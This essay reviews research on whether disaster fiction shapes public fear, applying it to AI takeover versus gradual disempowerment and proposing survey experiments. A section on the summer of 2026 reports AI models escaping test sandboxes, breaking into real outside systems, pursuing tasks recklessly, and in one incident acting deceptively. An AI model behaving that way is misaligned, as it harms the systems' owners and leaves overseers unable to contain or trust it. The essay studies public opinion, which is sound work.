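On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the surrounding area. More than 80 million people watched, about a third of the population. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze organised viewing parties, and conservatives called the film propaganda before they had seen it. The broadcast was therefore a strong test of whether a single work of fiction can change public opinion.

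In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans before and after *The Day After* was broadcast, on the same night. Views on weapons and nuclear war did not shift. The researchers also looked at messages to the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement. The only surprise was that President Reagan gained support, since campaigners had hoped to discredit his nuclear policy.

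Another survey, reported by Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) in *Fallout From The Day After*, found much more change. It questioned households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. In the second round, people thought about nuclear war more, believed they were less likely to survive one, had less desire to survive one, and had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. Even so, they were more likely to say they would do something against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film. Many of the other changes also appeared among people who had not watched it.

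The two results conflict less than they seem to. By the evening of the broadcast, Americans had been hearing about the film for weeks, so any effect of the publicity was already present in Crossen and colleagues' first calls. Schofield and Pavelchak started earlier and could detect that effect, but they also picked up the effects of other news, such as the Soviet delegation's walkout from missile talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast. The surveys also differed in what they measured, and a danger can become more vivid to people without changing their opinions about weapons policy.

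The film may also have come too late to frighten people much more. According to Powell's historical thesis on the period, Americans' sense that nuclear war was near had peaked in 1982 and was already falling. The film may have been more a result of that fear than a cause of it.

Reagan wrote that the television film *The Day After* "left me greatly depressed", though he went ahead with new missiles in Europe. He signed a treaty to remove them in 1987, but the arrival of a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, explains far more of that decision than the film does. Still, an opinion poll would miss this kind of influence on a single powerful person, as it would miss the American vice-president reading *AI 2027*.

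### *The Day After Tomorrow*

Nixon and Ghosh found slow harms like climate change hard to put into a story. In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Roland Emmerich solved this problem by speeding climate change up. Global warming shuts down the Gulf Stream, a wave sweeps through Manhattan, and a new ice age arrives within days. The film is therefore a rare test of whether fiction can change the kind of danger people imagine, as well as how much they fear it.

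Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change, hypothesized that *The Day After Tomorrow* would shift people's picture of climate change from gradual warming to abrupt catastrophe, according to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) describes two national surveys, one a week before the film's release and another four weeks later. The second included extra filmgoers so that the researchers could compare them with everyone else.

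In *The Day After Tomorrow*, a later account of the research on the film of that name, Leiserowitz reports that 83% of those who saw the film were concerned about global warming, against 72% of those who did not. Viewers were also more likely to believe that warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or start an ice age. This is good evidence that a film can replace a slow danger with a sudden one in viewers' minds. It is less clear whether the film misled them, because some scientists did take a shutdown of the current seriously, though not the film's version, in which New York freezes within a week.

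About 10% of Americans saw the film, so even if it caused the whole gap of 11 percentage points, it raised concern across the country by only about one point. The effect may have been smaller. Leiserowitz controlled for viewers' politics and background, but people who buy a ticket for a climate disaster film may differ from those who stay at home in other ways. A third survey, four months after the release, was meant to look for lasting effects, but Leiserowitz's account gives no results from it.

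In a British study, *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) surveyed the same 301 people at a Norwich cinema just before and just after the film, rather than comparing filmgoers with everyone else. Only 5% had come because of an interest in climate or the environment, while 74% had liked the trailer. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. About a quarter of viewers became more concerned, 12% became less concerned, and the rest gave the same answer both times.

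But afterwards, viewers thought they were less likely to experience climate change in their own lifetime. Their estimate of the chance fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale. Cinema audiences in Germany reacted similarly. One Norwich viewer asked how anybody could freeze the world in a day. The film had brought the danger to mind but also made it look like science fiction.

Someone who has watched Skynet start a nuclear war in a film may think about dangerous AI more often but believe in it less. That would give films about AI takeover both benefits and drawbacks, even for people who think takeover is the main risk.

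Concern in Norwich also rose about radioactive waste and the loss of species, which the film was not about. Some of the rise may come from asking people the same questions twice in one evening, with a loud film in between. But it suggests that a frightening story can make people more uneasy in general instead of drawing their attention away from other dangers. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reached a similar conclusion from experiments with headlines about AI.

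### After a month

*Environmental Literature as Persuasion* (Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) reports the first experiment on reading climate fiction. To measure the stories' effects, the researchers randomly assigned 1,671 Americans who were already concerned or cautious about global warming to one of three groups. One group read "The Tamarisk Hunter" by Paolo Bacigalupi, set in a parched future American West. Another read "In-Flight Entertainment" by Helen Simpson, a realist story about how people avoid or accept the truth about the climate. A control group read a story by David Foster Wallace on another subject.

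Readers of either climate story became more worried, thought the issue more important, and were more likely to expect droughts, poverty and harm to themselves. These effects were small, and a month later the researchers could no longer distinguish them from zero.

In *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, Schneider-Mayerson was somewhat surprised to find that Simpson's quiet story set in the present worked about as well as a dystopia. This is encouraging for writers of drift stories, but the comparison isn't quite the one that matters for AI, since neither story turns the climate into a scheming enemy.

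The effects of television may last a little longer. *Climate Fiction, Real Impact* describes a trial with 1,014 people, some of whom watched an episode of the political drama *Madam Secretary* about climate change. The researchers asked about their beliefs right afterwards, three to five days later, and seven to ten days later. The effects shrank, but many were still there at the end. The researchers didn't measure them at a month, so the two experiments don't conflict.

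All of these studies gave people one film, episode or story. Schneider-Mayerson thinks the effect of a single exposure is a lower limit, because people meet the same message again in novels, news and conversation. If so, takeover stories have a large advantage over stories about slow, structural risks. Viewers see the hostile machine again in sequels, jokes and newspaper pictures of red-eyed robots, while a reader who finishes "The Machine Stops" may not meet another story like it for years.

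Novels and films also reach different audiences. Schneider-Mayerson found that readers of climate fiction tend to be younger, more liberal and already more concerned than people who don't read it. Most AI stories about gradual decline without a villain are in prose, so they probably reach people who already worry about AI. But a disaster film can reach people who were drawn only by the trailer, as the Norwich filmgoers show.

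### Absorbed in a story

Narrative transportation is psychologists' term for the feeling of being lost in a story. In 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock measured it by asking readers how much they agreed, for example, that they could picture themselves in the scene or that their mind had wandered. In the story used in their main experiments, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre.

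The more absorbed readers were in the story, the more their beliefs matched it. Absorbed readers were more likely to think, for example, that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. Whether the researchers had presented the story as fact or fiction made little difference. Absorbed readers also noticed fewer parts of it that seemed false. Schneider-Mayerson, Weik von Mossner and colleagues (2023) explain in *Empirical Ecocriticism* that people who are caught up in a story are less likely to argue with it in their heads.

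Fiction could plausibly skew concern this way, and it did so here with a rare crime and a frightening culprit. But a story doesn't need a culprit to absorb people. Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test*, a summary by a research network, reports that absorption and identification with the characters explained many of the effects of both climate stories. *How Does Fiction Reading Influence Empathy?* found that the effect of reading fiction on empathy depended on how emotionally involved readers became.

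Much of this evidence comes from studies that only measure absorption, so it can't show whether absorption changed readers' beliefs or whether readers who already half agreed were more easily absorbed. *Empowering Stories*, a pair of experiments about characters who take charge of their lives, addressed this by manipulating absorption directly in its second experiment, and concluded that absorption does help a story persuade.

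A film about the benefits office would therefore need a person whose life the audience can imagine living. An account of twelve small steps may be less absorbing than the story of one person in the waiting room, even when both are true.

### The missing experiment on AI

No experiment seems to have shown one group a story about slow AI drift and another a story about AI takeover, then compared their fears. Several recent studies come close. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested whether briefings that describe AI in human terms change people's views, and also included a set of alarming articles about large-scale risks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts one of four texts, including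 an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* that contains a vivid near-future scenario. All of these studies used articles or arguments, and none compared a danger that has a villain with one that doesn't.

Pintér (2026) reviews research on science fiction and AI and concludes that science fiction gives people a shared frame for thinking about AI, but that its effect on ordinary people's views is complicated and depends heavily on context.

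*The As-If Machine* (2026), the closest thing to an AI-era test of stories, used AI-written stories to help people imagine how a distant policy risk might affect their own lives. The stories moved attitudes about protecting satellites from hackers by 0.54 standard deviations more than a ready-made vignette did, enough to take an average person past about 70% of the comparison group. For science funding, the difference was only 0.16. The researchers suggest this is because people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage.

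If they are right, the effects of films about nuclear war and climate change may be a poor guide to how stories about AI would affect people. In 1983, nearly every American already had an opinion about nuclear weapons. Few people have a settled opinion about 100 hospitals sharing one triage tool, so a good story about that could change their views much more. But a story about people's own lives may also distract them from the politics, which is a particular problem when the danger comes from how institutions interact.

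The missing experiment would not be hard to design. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) describe how researchers can simulate future technologies, assign people to different versions of the future, and measure what they think and do. They suspect that scientists have avoided such work because it is hard to know whether people would react to the real future as they do to an imagined one, and they suggest that more immersive methods could help.

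An experiment could show one group the benefits-office film with a corrupt director and another the version with three ordinary directors. A third group could watch a film in which the software seizes power, and a fourth something unrelated. The researchers would then ask viewers to name dangers from AI without any prompting, ask how likely each was, and offer them a chance to give away part of their fee. They would ask again a month later. If two films differed in their effect by a fifth of a standard deviation, the researchers would need about 400 people per film to have a good chance of detecting the difference. For a tenth, they would need about 1,600 per film, more than most studies of climate fiction have had in total.

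### Does gloom make people give up?

Stories of slow decline could make people feel helpless. Reagan's communications director made this complaint about *The Day After*, and Shepherd had a similar worry about gloomy AI stories, including *Writing Doom*. In *The Influence of Climate Fiction*, Schneider-Mayerson (2018) surveyed 161 readers and found that many came to associate climate change with intensely negative emotions, which might discourage them from acting.

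The surveys only partly support the worry. Schofield and Pavelchak found that people felt less able to prevent a nuclear war but were more willing to try to prevent one. In Norwich, 44% of viewers said they would do more about climate change than they already did, and just over 4% saw no point in doing anything.

It is easier to say this than to act on it, however. One month later, Lowe and colleagues could gather only 11 of the viewers for discussion groups. Some were recycling more, but one said the feelings fade "as you get on with your day-to-day life". Schneider-Mayerson mentions a teacher in Texas who rethought her priorities because of a climate novel, and whose household then started using recyclable shopping bags.

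In *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations*, Shreedhar, Sabherwal and Maldonado (2024) ran an experiment comparing the effects of fiction and facts on feelings and actual behaviour. They divided 1,085 British adults among five groups. One read scientific information about climate change, one read an unrelated story, and the other three read, heard or watched a story about George, who eats a vegan lunch and signs a petition asking his employer to cut its emissions. People who read the facts felt sadder and guiltier than those who read about George, but were also more supportive of climate policies. Those who watched George felt more hopeful and gave more of their earnings to environmental charities than those who read or heard the same story.

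So sadness did not stop people from supporting change, and a hopeful story increased giving the most. The result also weakens the argument that a shortage of stories must skew what people worry about, since a page of plain information won more support for policy than written fiction did.

None of this evidence tests stories about slow decline. *The Day After* and *The Day After Tomorrow* are disaster films. *Empowering Stories* found that a strong main character can make absorbed readers feel more in control of their own lives, at least for a while. The rebels in drift stories usually lose, so reading several of these stories could plausibly make people feel less in control.

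### Someone to blame

Giving a story a culprit might help, because anger moves people to act. The sociologist William Gamson argued this in *Talking Politics* (1992), after listening to working people around Boston discuss the news. He thought people tend to put up with troubles they blame on abstract forces, but may organise if they blame someone in particular. In 2008 Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears combined 182 results on protest and similar action. People were more likely to take part if they felt their group had been wronged, and also if they thought the group could succeed. Much of that evidence is correlational, and some people may come to feel wronged only after joining a protest.

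Evidence from the films is thin and mixed. *The Day After Tomorrow* has politicians as villains and scientists as heroes, but 67% of the Norwich viewers said everybody was responsible for climate change, while 24% named governments and world leaders. Fewer than 3% planned to lobby the government or join an environmental group. In the United States, Leiserowitz found that the film affected how people intended to vote, apparently because it made the Bush administration look bad. Unlike the British viewers, the Americans could vote against that administration in an upcoming election.

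A villain can also direct anger or fear at the wrong people. Schneider-Mayerson surveyed readers of Bacigalupi's *The Water Knife*, a violent thriller about states fighting over water in a parched American Southwest. Its pulpy, page-turning style seems to have attracted more conservative and moderate readers than most climate fiction does, and the book seemed to make readers sympathise more with climate migrants. But its conspiratorial mood, in which nobody can be trusted, seemed to backfire. Bacigalupi had meant readers to pity people without water, yet a cashier in Pennsylvania, who described himself as very liberal, was frightened by the thought of what they might do to him.

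A drift story can give people a target without inventing a villain by showing who could stop the process, whether or not they caused it. In the benefits office story, the council could order a recheck of 500 refusals for a small part of the money the software saves. An audience could want the recheck, and a councillor in the audience could propose it.

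## What the public fears about AI, and whether it is skewed

People who complain that films about killer robots distort the debate on AI may be making any of three claims, each of which could be true even if the other two are false. Some mean that the public fears an AI takeover more than everyday harms such as job losses. Others accept that people worry about everyday harms, but think a takeover is all that comes to mind when they picture an AI catastrophe. Others worry less about the public than about officials and funders, who may be spending time and money on the wrong danger.

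Experts often assume that public fears about AI are skewed. Most of those interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought the dominant stories came from science fiction writers' imaginations rather than from the state of the technology. One said that books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom told such wonderful stories about superintelligence that it had become "a very easy thing to talk about", but that this didn't make it the greatest risk. These interviews record what experts believe about the public, so they can't show what the public believes.

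### Takeover and everyday harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether fear of extinction crowds out other fears about AI. Between February and June 2024, the two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a convenient result.

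Each participant saw either five headlines with their opening lines or none. Some read only about AI as a threat to human survival, while others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in how sensational they were. Across the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

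In the last experiment, 4,800 Americans rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones. They also thought present harms were more likely, but expected both kinds to matter about equally if they happened. Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but ratings for present harms remained higher.

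One result did look like distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look positive by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

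Showing people five headlines is a poor test of how a lifetime of films affects them. Most people in the control group had probably seen *The Terminator* or something like it, so if films had raised everyone's fear over forty years, comparing the groups would not reveal it. Such an increase should still have appeared in the overall ratings, but present harms ranked first there.

The bigger limit is that Hoes and Gilardi compared existential risks with present harms, and did not compare AI takeover with gradual disempowerment. Gradual disempowerment is neither a present harm, like a biased hiring tool, nor a system escaping human control. Their experiments are good evidence that talk of extinction has not crowded out concern about bias and misinformation, but they don't show whether it has crowded out concern about a slow loss of influence.

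### What moves people to act

Campaigners have reason to find out which fears matter most. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk, and the others work for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. All four want stricter rules, partly because they take the risk of extinction seriously.

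There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Participants answered 15 questions. In each, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall. It did best among 18- to 24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth.

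This method measures only relative strength, so one theme has to come last even if people find all six alarming. It also measures willingness to act rather than fear. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In Seismic's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. The two fears are therefore about equally common, but only one of them works well as the subject of a petition. Fiske found the same gap between fear and action in research on nuclear war.

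People in the focus groups cared deeply about their work, but they rarely connected even the threat to their jobs with anything a government might do, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. Gamson would have expected this, since nobody in particular was to blame.

A nearer threat doesn't necessarily worry people more, either. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and a control group read no date. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about losing a job, perhaps because it sounded more believable. Gilbert's argument about imminent threats implies the opposite. Support for policies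 such as retraining hardly changed in any group.

### The summer of 2026

All of this research predates the summer of 2026, when AI models broke into real computer systems during tests. In the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models, an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. It then hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

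The research firm Engagious was testing messages about AI at the time. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarizes sessions the firm ran in late July and again in August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script, to show how they were reacting. The firm was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, so it was not a neutral observer. The summary doesn't give the number of participants or identify who paid for the tests.

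In July, participants were told to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the appeal to the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and warnings of catastrophe no longer seemed like scaremongering to them. They began mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

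The films probably came up partly because the August script itself mentioned Hollywood and science fiction. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the effect of the incident is hard to isolate. Still, most people in the July groups must have seen films about hostile machines, and the warnings struck many of them as far-fetched. The danger seemed plausible to people only after a real case, and then the films gave them a way to talk about it. This fits the finding from Norwich that a disaster film can make a danger feel like science fiction. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect the same of AI films, but they have no experiment to show it.

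By the autumn, fear of AI acting on its own was common. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) describes a poll by the news organisation Politico in which most respondents thought AI could destroy humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. News organisations tend to favour striking numbers, but Quinnipiac, a university that polls on many subjects, also found widespread concern.

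Everyday worries were just as widespread. In a joint poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024.

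A larger gap appears when a poll asks about many harms at once. YouGov, a commercial polling company, found that 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy. That question covered all technology, including nuclear weapons, so it is only a rough guide to fears about AI.

The magazine *The Argument* surveyed 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, and 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. But voters can care about an issue without ranking it in their top two. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not rank AI as a top issue, which leaves only about 2% who did both. So roughly two-thirds of the voters who ranked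 AI as a top issue did not think extinction likely and were worried about something else to do with AI.

The claim that people fear an AI takeover more than everyday harms has little support. Before the break-ins, most comparisons found that people feared everyday harms more. Afterward, the two fears looked roughly equal, although the pollsters asked different questions and nobody surveyed the same people throughout the summer.

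### What people picture

Nobody seems to have asked a large sample to describe an AI catastrophe in their own words. The closest is the survey in Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), where 57% of the 5,023 adults surveyed rated the risks of AI for society as high. Pew asked these people for their main reason, and its *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* sorts the answers. The largest group, 27%, wrote about AI eroding human abilities and relationships. Another 18% wrote about misinformation, 17% about people's ability to control AI, and 11% about crime and other malicious uses.

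So the most common answer was a slow harm that nobody intends. One teacher, unprompted, came close to telling a drift story, listing curiosity, problem-solving and creativity among the traits that AI was "slowly taking over from us". Some of the 17% who wrote about control also feared something other than rebellious machines. One man expected society to be too slow to regulate such a fast-moving technology.

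But Pew asked about risks to society, and someone who writes about lazy students could still think of Skynet when asked how AI might end civilisation. The same goes for Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the highway where he works. His example has no villain, but it is about losing a job rather than the end of civilisation.

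Quinnipiac asked more directly about harm to humanity. When people had to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. This counts against the claim that people can picture only a takeover. But neither option covered harm that nobody intends, so a respondent with the benefits office in mind would have had nothing to choose. People may lack a picture of a catastrophe without a villain, whether a machine or a dictator.

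Some people do blame a system. In Seismic's focus groups, a respondent from Florida said that capitalism could not run without cheap or free labour. That is closer to a structural explanation than the complaint of a respondent from Illinois that rich "tech bros" saw only dollar signs, which matches the plot of the mogul film. But the Florida respondent's explanation still has winners who profit from the harm.

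People also tend to miss causes that are out of sight. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, with 960 Americans and a fictional chatbot called Waso. Each person imagined an everyday use, such as asking Waso for trivia questions or for a nut-free recipe for an allergic friend. Half said what could go wrong. The other half read about a failure, such as a recipe with nuts in it, and judged how likely it was.

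Of the answers about what could go wrong, 28% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 27% mentioned made-up information. People mostly named faults they could see on the screen, and hardly anyone mentioned the company decisions that caused them, such as how to collect training data or not explaining what a system can't do.

The study by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues is only indirect evidence about fears of AI catastrophe, because its scenarios involved ordinary uses of a chatbot and 93% of the participants already used such tools. In two scenarios the chatbot had the same kind of fault, but people worried about false beliefs in the trivia quiz and about injury in the kitchen. Since the setting shaped the harm they thought of, a poll that mentions robots is likely to lead people to name harms involving robots.

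Existing questions about control don't distinguish an AI takeover from gradual drift. In the experiment for *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, participants rated their agreement with statements about humans losing control to AI. The Associated Press poll included a question about keeping AI "under human control". Someone who agrees might be thinking of a takeover like Skynet's, or of an office where no one can change a decision. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes researchers' own use of the term "loss of control" as diverse and divided, and some work on gradual disempowerment doesn't use the term at all.

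The same paper summarises a distinction from the philosopher Adam Bales that could help pollsters write better questions. Under domination, AI systems exercise power over people. Under incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they need. Under disenfranchisement, they play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Even an AI-run benefits office that made no errors could be a small case of disenfranchisement. A pollster could ask about each of the three in plain words.

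The wording of messages about slow harms would need testing. In July, Engagious tested the argument that AI makes people dumber. It did poorly because users didn't think AI was making them dumber, though they did worry about children. In August, the firm's argument that "AI is dehumanizing" scored much better. People can therefore react to a slow harm, but they seem quicker to see it in others than in themselves.

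### Officials and funders

Hoes and Gilardi found that ordinary people can worry about two things at once, but institutions have limited budgets. If a research fund has 100 million to spend, any money it spends on keeping models inside their sandboxes can't go to measuring how dependent hospitals have become on one supplier. So a dramatic story could skew how the fund spends its money even if it doesn't skew public opinion.

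There is some evidence that discussion of existential risk from AI reached the top levels of government. *Big bang, low bar*, which defends taking that risk seriously, notes that the subject had come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. An editorial in *Nature* had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and deal with present risks.

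Another part of the British government disagreed. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords, the upper chamber of parliament, called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation. It did not rule out catastrophe.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) makes the most developed argument that stories steer policy. It examines three texts closely. One is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that a superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity. Another is a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks technology can solve any material problem. The third is by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on harm to marginalised communities.

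They read each text as belonging to a camp that makes the future look more settled than it is, which narrows the choices that seem worth discussing. One camp expects catastrophe and concludes that governments need an off switch and strict international control. Another believes progress is bound to bring abundance and concludes that regulation only delays it. Some scholars who write about present harms see them as so deeply rooted that reform looks futile. Andreessen also associates critics with Frankenstein and the Terminator, so people can use film villains to dismiss worries about AI as well as to spread them.

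Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one text for each camp and did not interview any officials or funders, so their paper shows how a story could narrow policy, but not that one has done so. One of their examples counts against the claim that takeover stories have captured governments. They say that scholars of present harms informed the European Union's AI Act, which they describe as focusing on those harms rather than on speculative future ones.

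*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that investment in AI and talk of extinction may have grown at the same time because ChatGPT caused both, not because the talk fed the hype. The paper accepts that talk of existential risk could distract people if it is very abstract, deals only with future systems and plays down present harms.

If officials think mainly of takeover, they may have got the idea from research rather than films. Jedlička describes gradual scenarios as a recent addition to research on existential risk, and cites accounts of sudden takeover that go back to 2008. For years, then, the research would have given officials much the same picture as *The Terminator*. The research is changing, since the Singapore Consensus already counts people passively ceding control as a form of loss of control.

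### If takeover is the larger danger

Public concern about AI is skewed only if it is out of proportion to the dangers, and takeover may deserve the most concern. Christiano's 2026 warning of a takeover within three years and the break-ins are both reasons to think so. People who fear that an AI will escape its makers' control can now cite these as well as films.

The break-ins were not attempts to seize power, however. Anthropic concluded that in its four cases, its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Those cases are closer to dangerous accidents than to Skynet. The Hugging Face incident is more worrying because it involved deception. Four leading companies had incidents of this kind within months of one another, which suggests a weakness in how the industry tests its models. The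 same events can therefore support both the fear of takeover and the fear that competition is wearing down safety checks.

Consulting experts can't settle whether the public's fears are skewed, either, because experts disagree. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what would happen next and what would cause it, and seldom about the current facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects countermeasures to keep up with dangerous systems, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that a single failure could be final. New evidence could in principle change either man's mind, and the summer's break-ins probably support Yampolskiy's view. Podcast guests are a small sample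 of experts, though, and more talkative than most.

Even if takeover is the larger danger, it would matter if people could picture nothing else, because other risks need different remedies. Engagious tested a list of policies that included government testing, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. All three would help against a model that breaks into other companies, but such a list is most likely to miss gradual disempowerment. Every system in the benefits office would pass its tests, there would be no incident to report, and the city would not want to use the switch. Incident reports would help more with correlated failures, and tests that bind every company would ease the pressure to cut corners.

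Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about jobs and children will lead to rules, such as independent audits and legal liability, that also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that the campaigns could instead stall at something like age limits for chatbots.

### An experiment on what comes to mind

To find out whether people picture only an AI takeover, researchers could survey a random sample of 3,000 adults and ask an open-ended question before showing any list of risks: "Imagine that it is 2050 and AI has turned out to be a catastrophe for humanity. In a few sentences, describe what happened." Two readers unaware of the study's purpose would then sort each answer by who, if anyone, intended the harm and how fast it came. The answers below are made up.

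| Answer | Who intends the harm | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| "The machines decided they didn't need us" | A machine | Sudden |
| "A dictator used it to watch everybody" | A person | Gradual |
| "Every hospital and bank went down the same day" | Nobody | Sudden |
| "Nobody had work and nobody could change anything" | Nobody | Gradual |

If people can picture only a takeover, nearly every answer would resemble the one about machines. With 3,000 people, the researchers could estimate even rare answers quite precisely. If 5% described a gradual harm that nobody intended, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point.

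To test whether films influence people's answers, the researchers could ask half the sample to name a film or series about AI before writing their answers and the other half afterwards. With 1,500 people in each half, they would have a good chance of detecting a rise in takeover answers from 40% to 45%. Finding no difference would be hard to interpret, because films might have no influence or might already be on everyone's mind.

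Participants would then read short accounts of a takeover, gradual disempowerment, a correlated failure and the competitive erosion of oversight. All four would end with people permanently unable to decide their own future, and a language model could rewrite them in the same style, as ChatGPT did with the headlines. Participants would rate how likely and how bad each scenario was, and say whether they had thought of it before. A far-fetched fifth account, such as chatbots persuading everybody to stop sleeping, would show how much people tend to agree with any survey item.

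A few hundred parliamentary staff and grant-makers could answer the same questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey of AI experts, so a specialist sample is feasible. If these staff and grant-makers described takeovers much more often than the public did, the third complaint would finally have some evidence.

The most informative respondents would be those who described a takeover in the blank box and then read about gradual disempowerment. If most of them rated it as likely and as bad as a takeover, and said it had never occurred to them, a shortage of stories would be a reasonable explanation for why they hadn't mentioned it, and a good film might change what they worry about. If they found it unlikely, or thought a comfortable life without much influence didn't sound so terrible, a film would have to change their opinion as well as introduce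 the idea.
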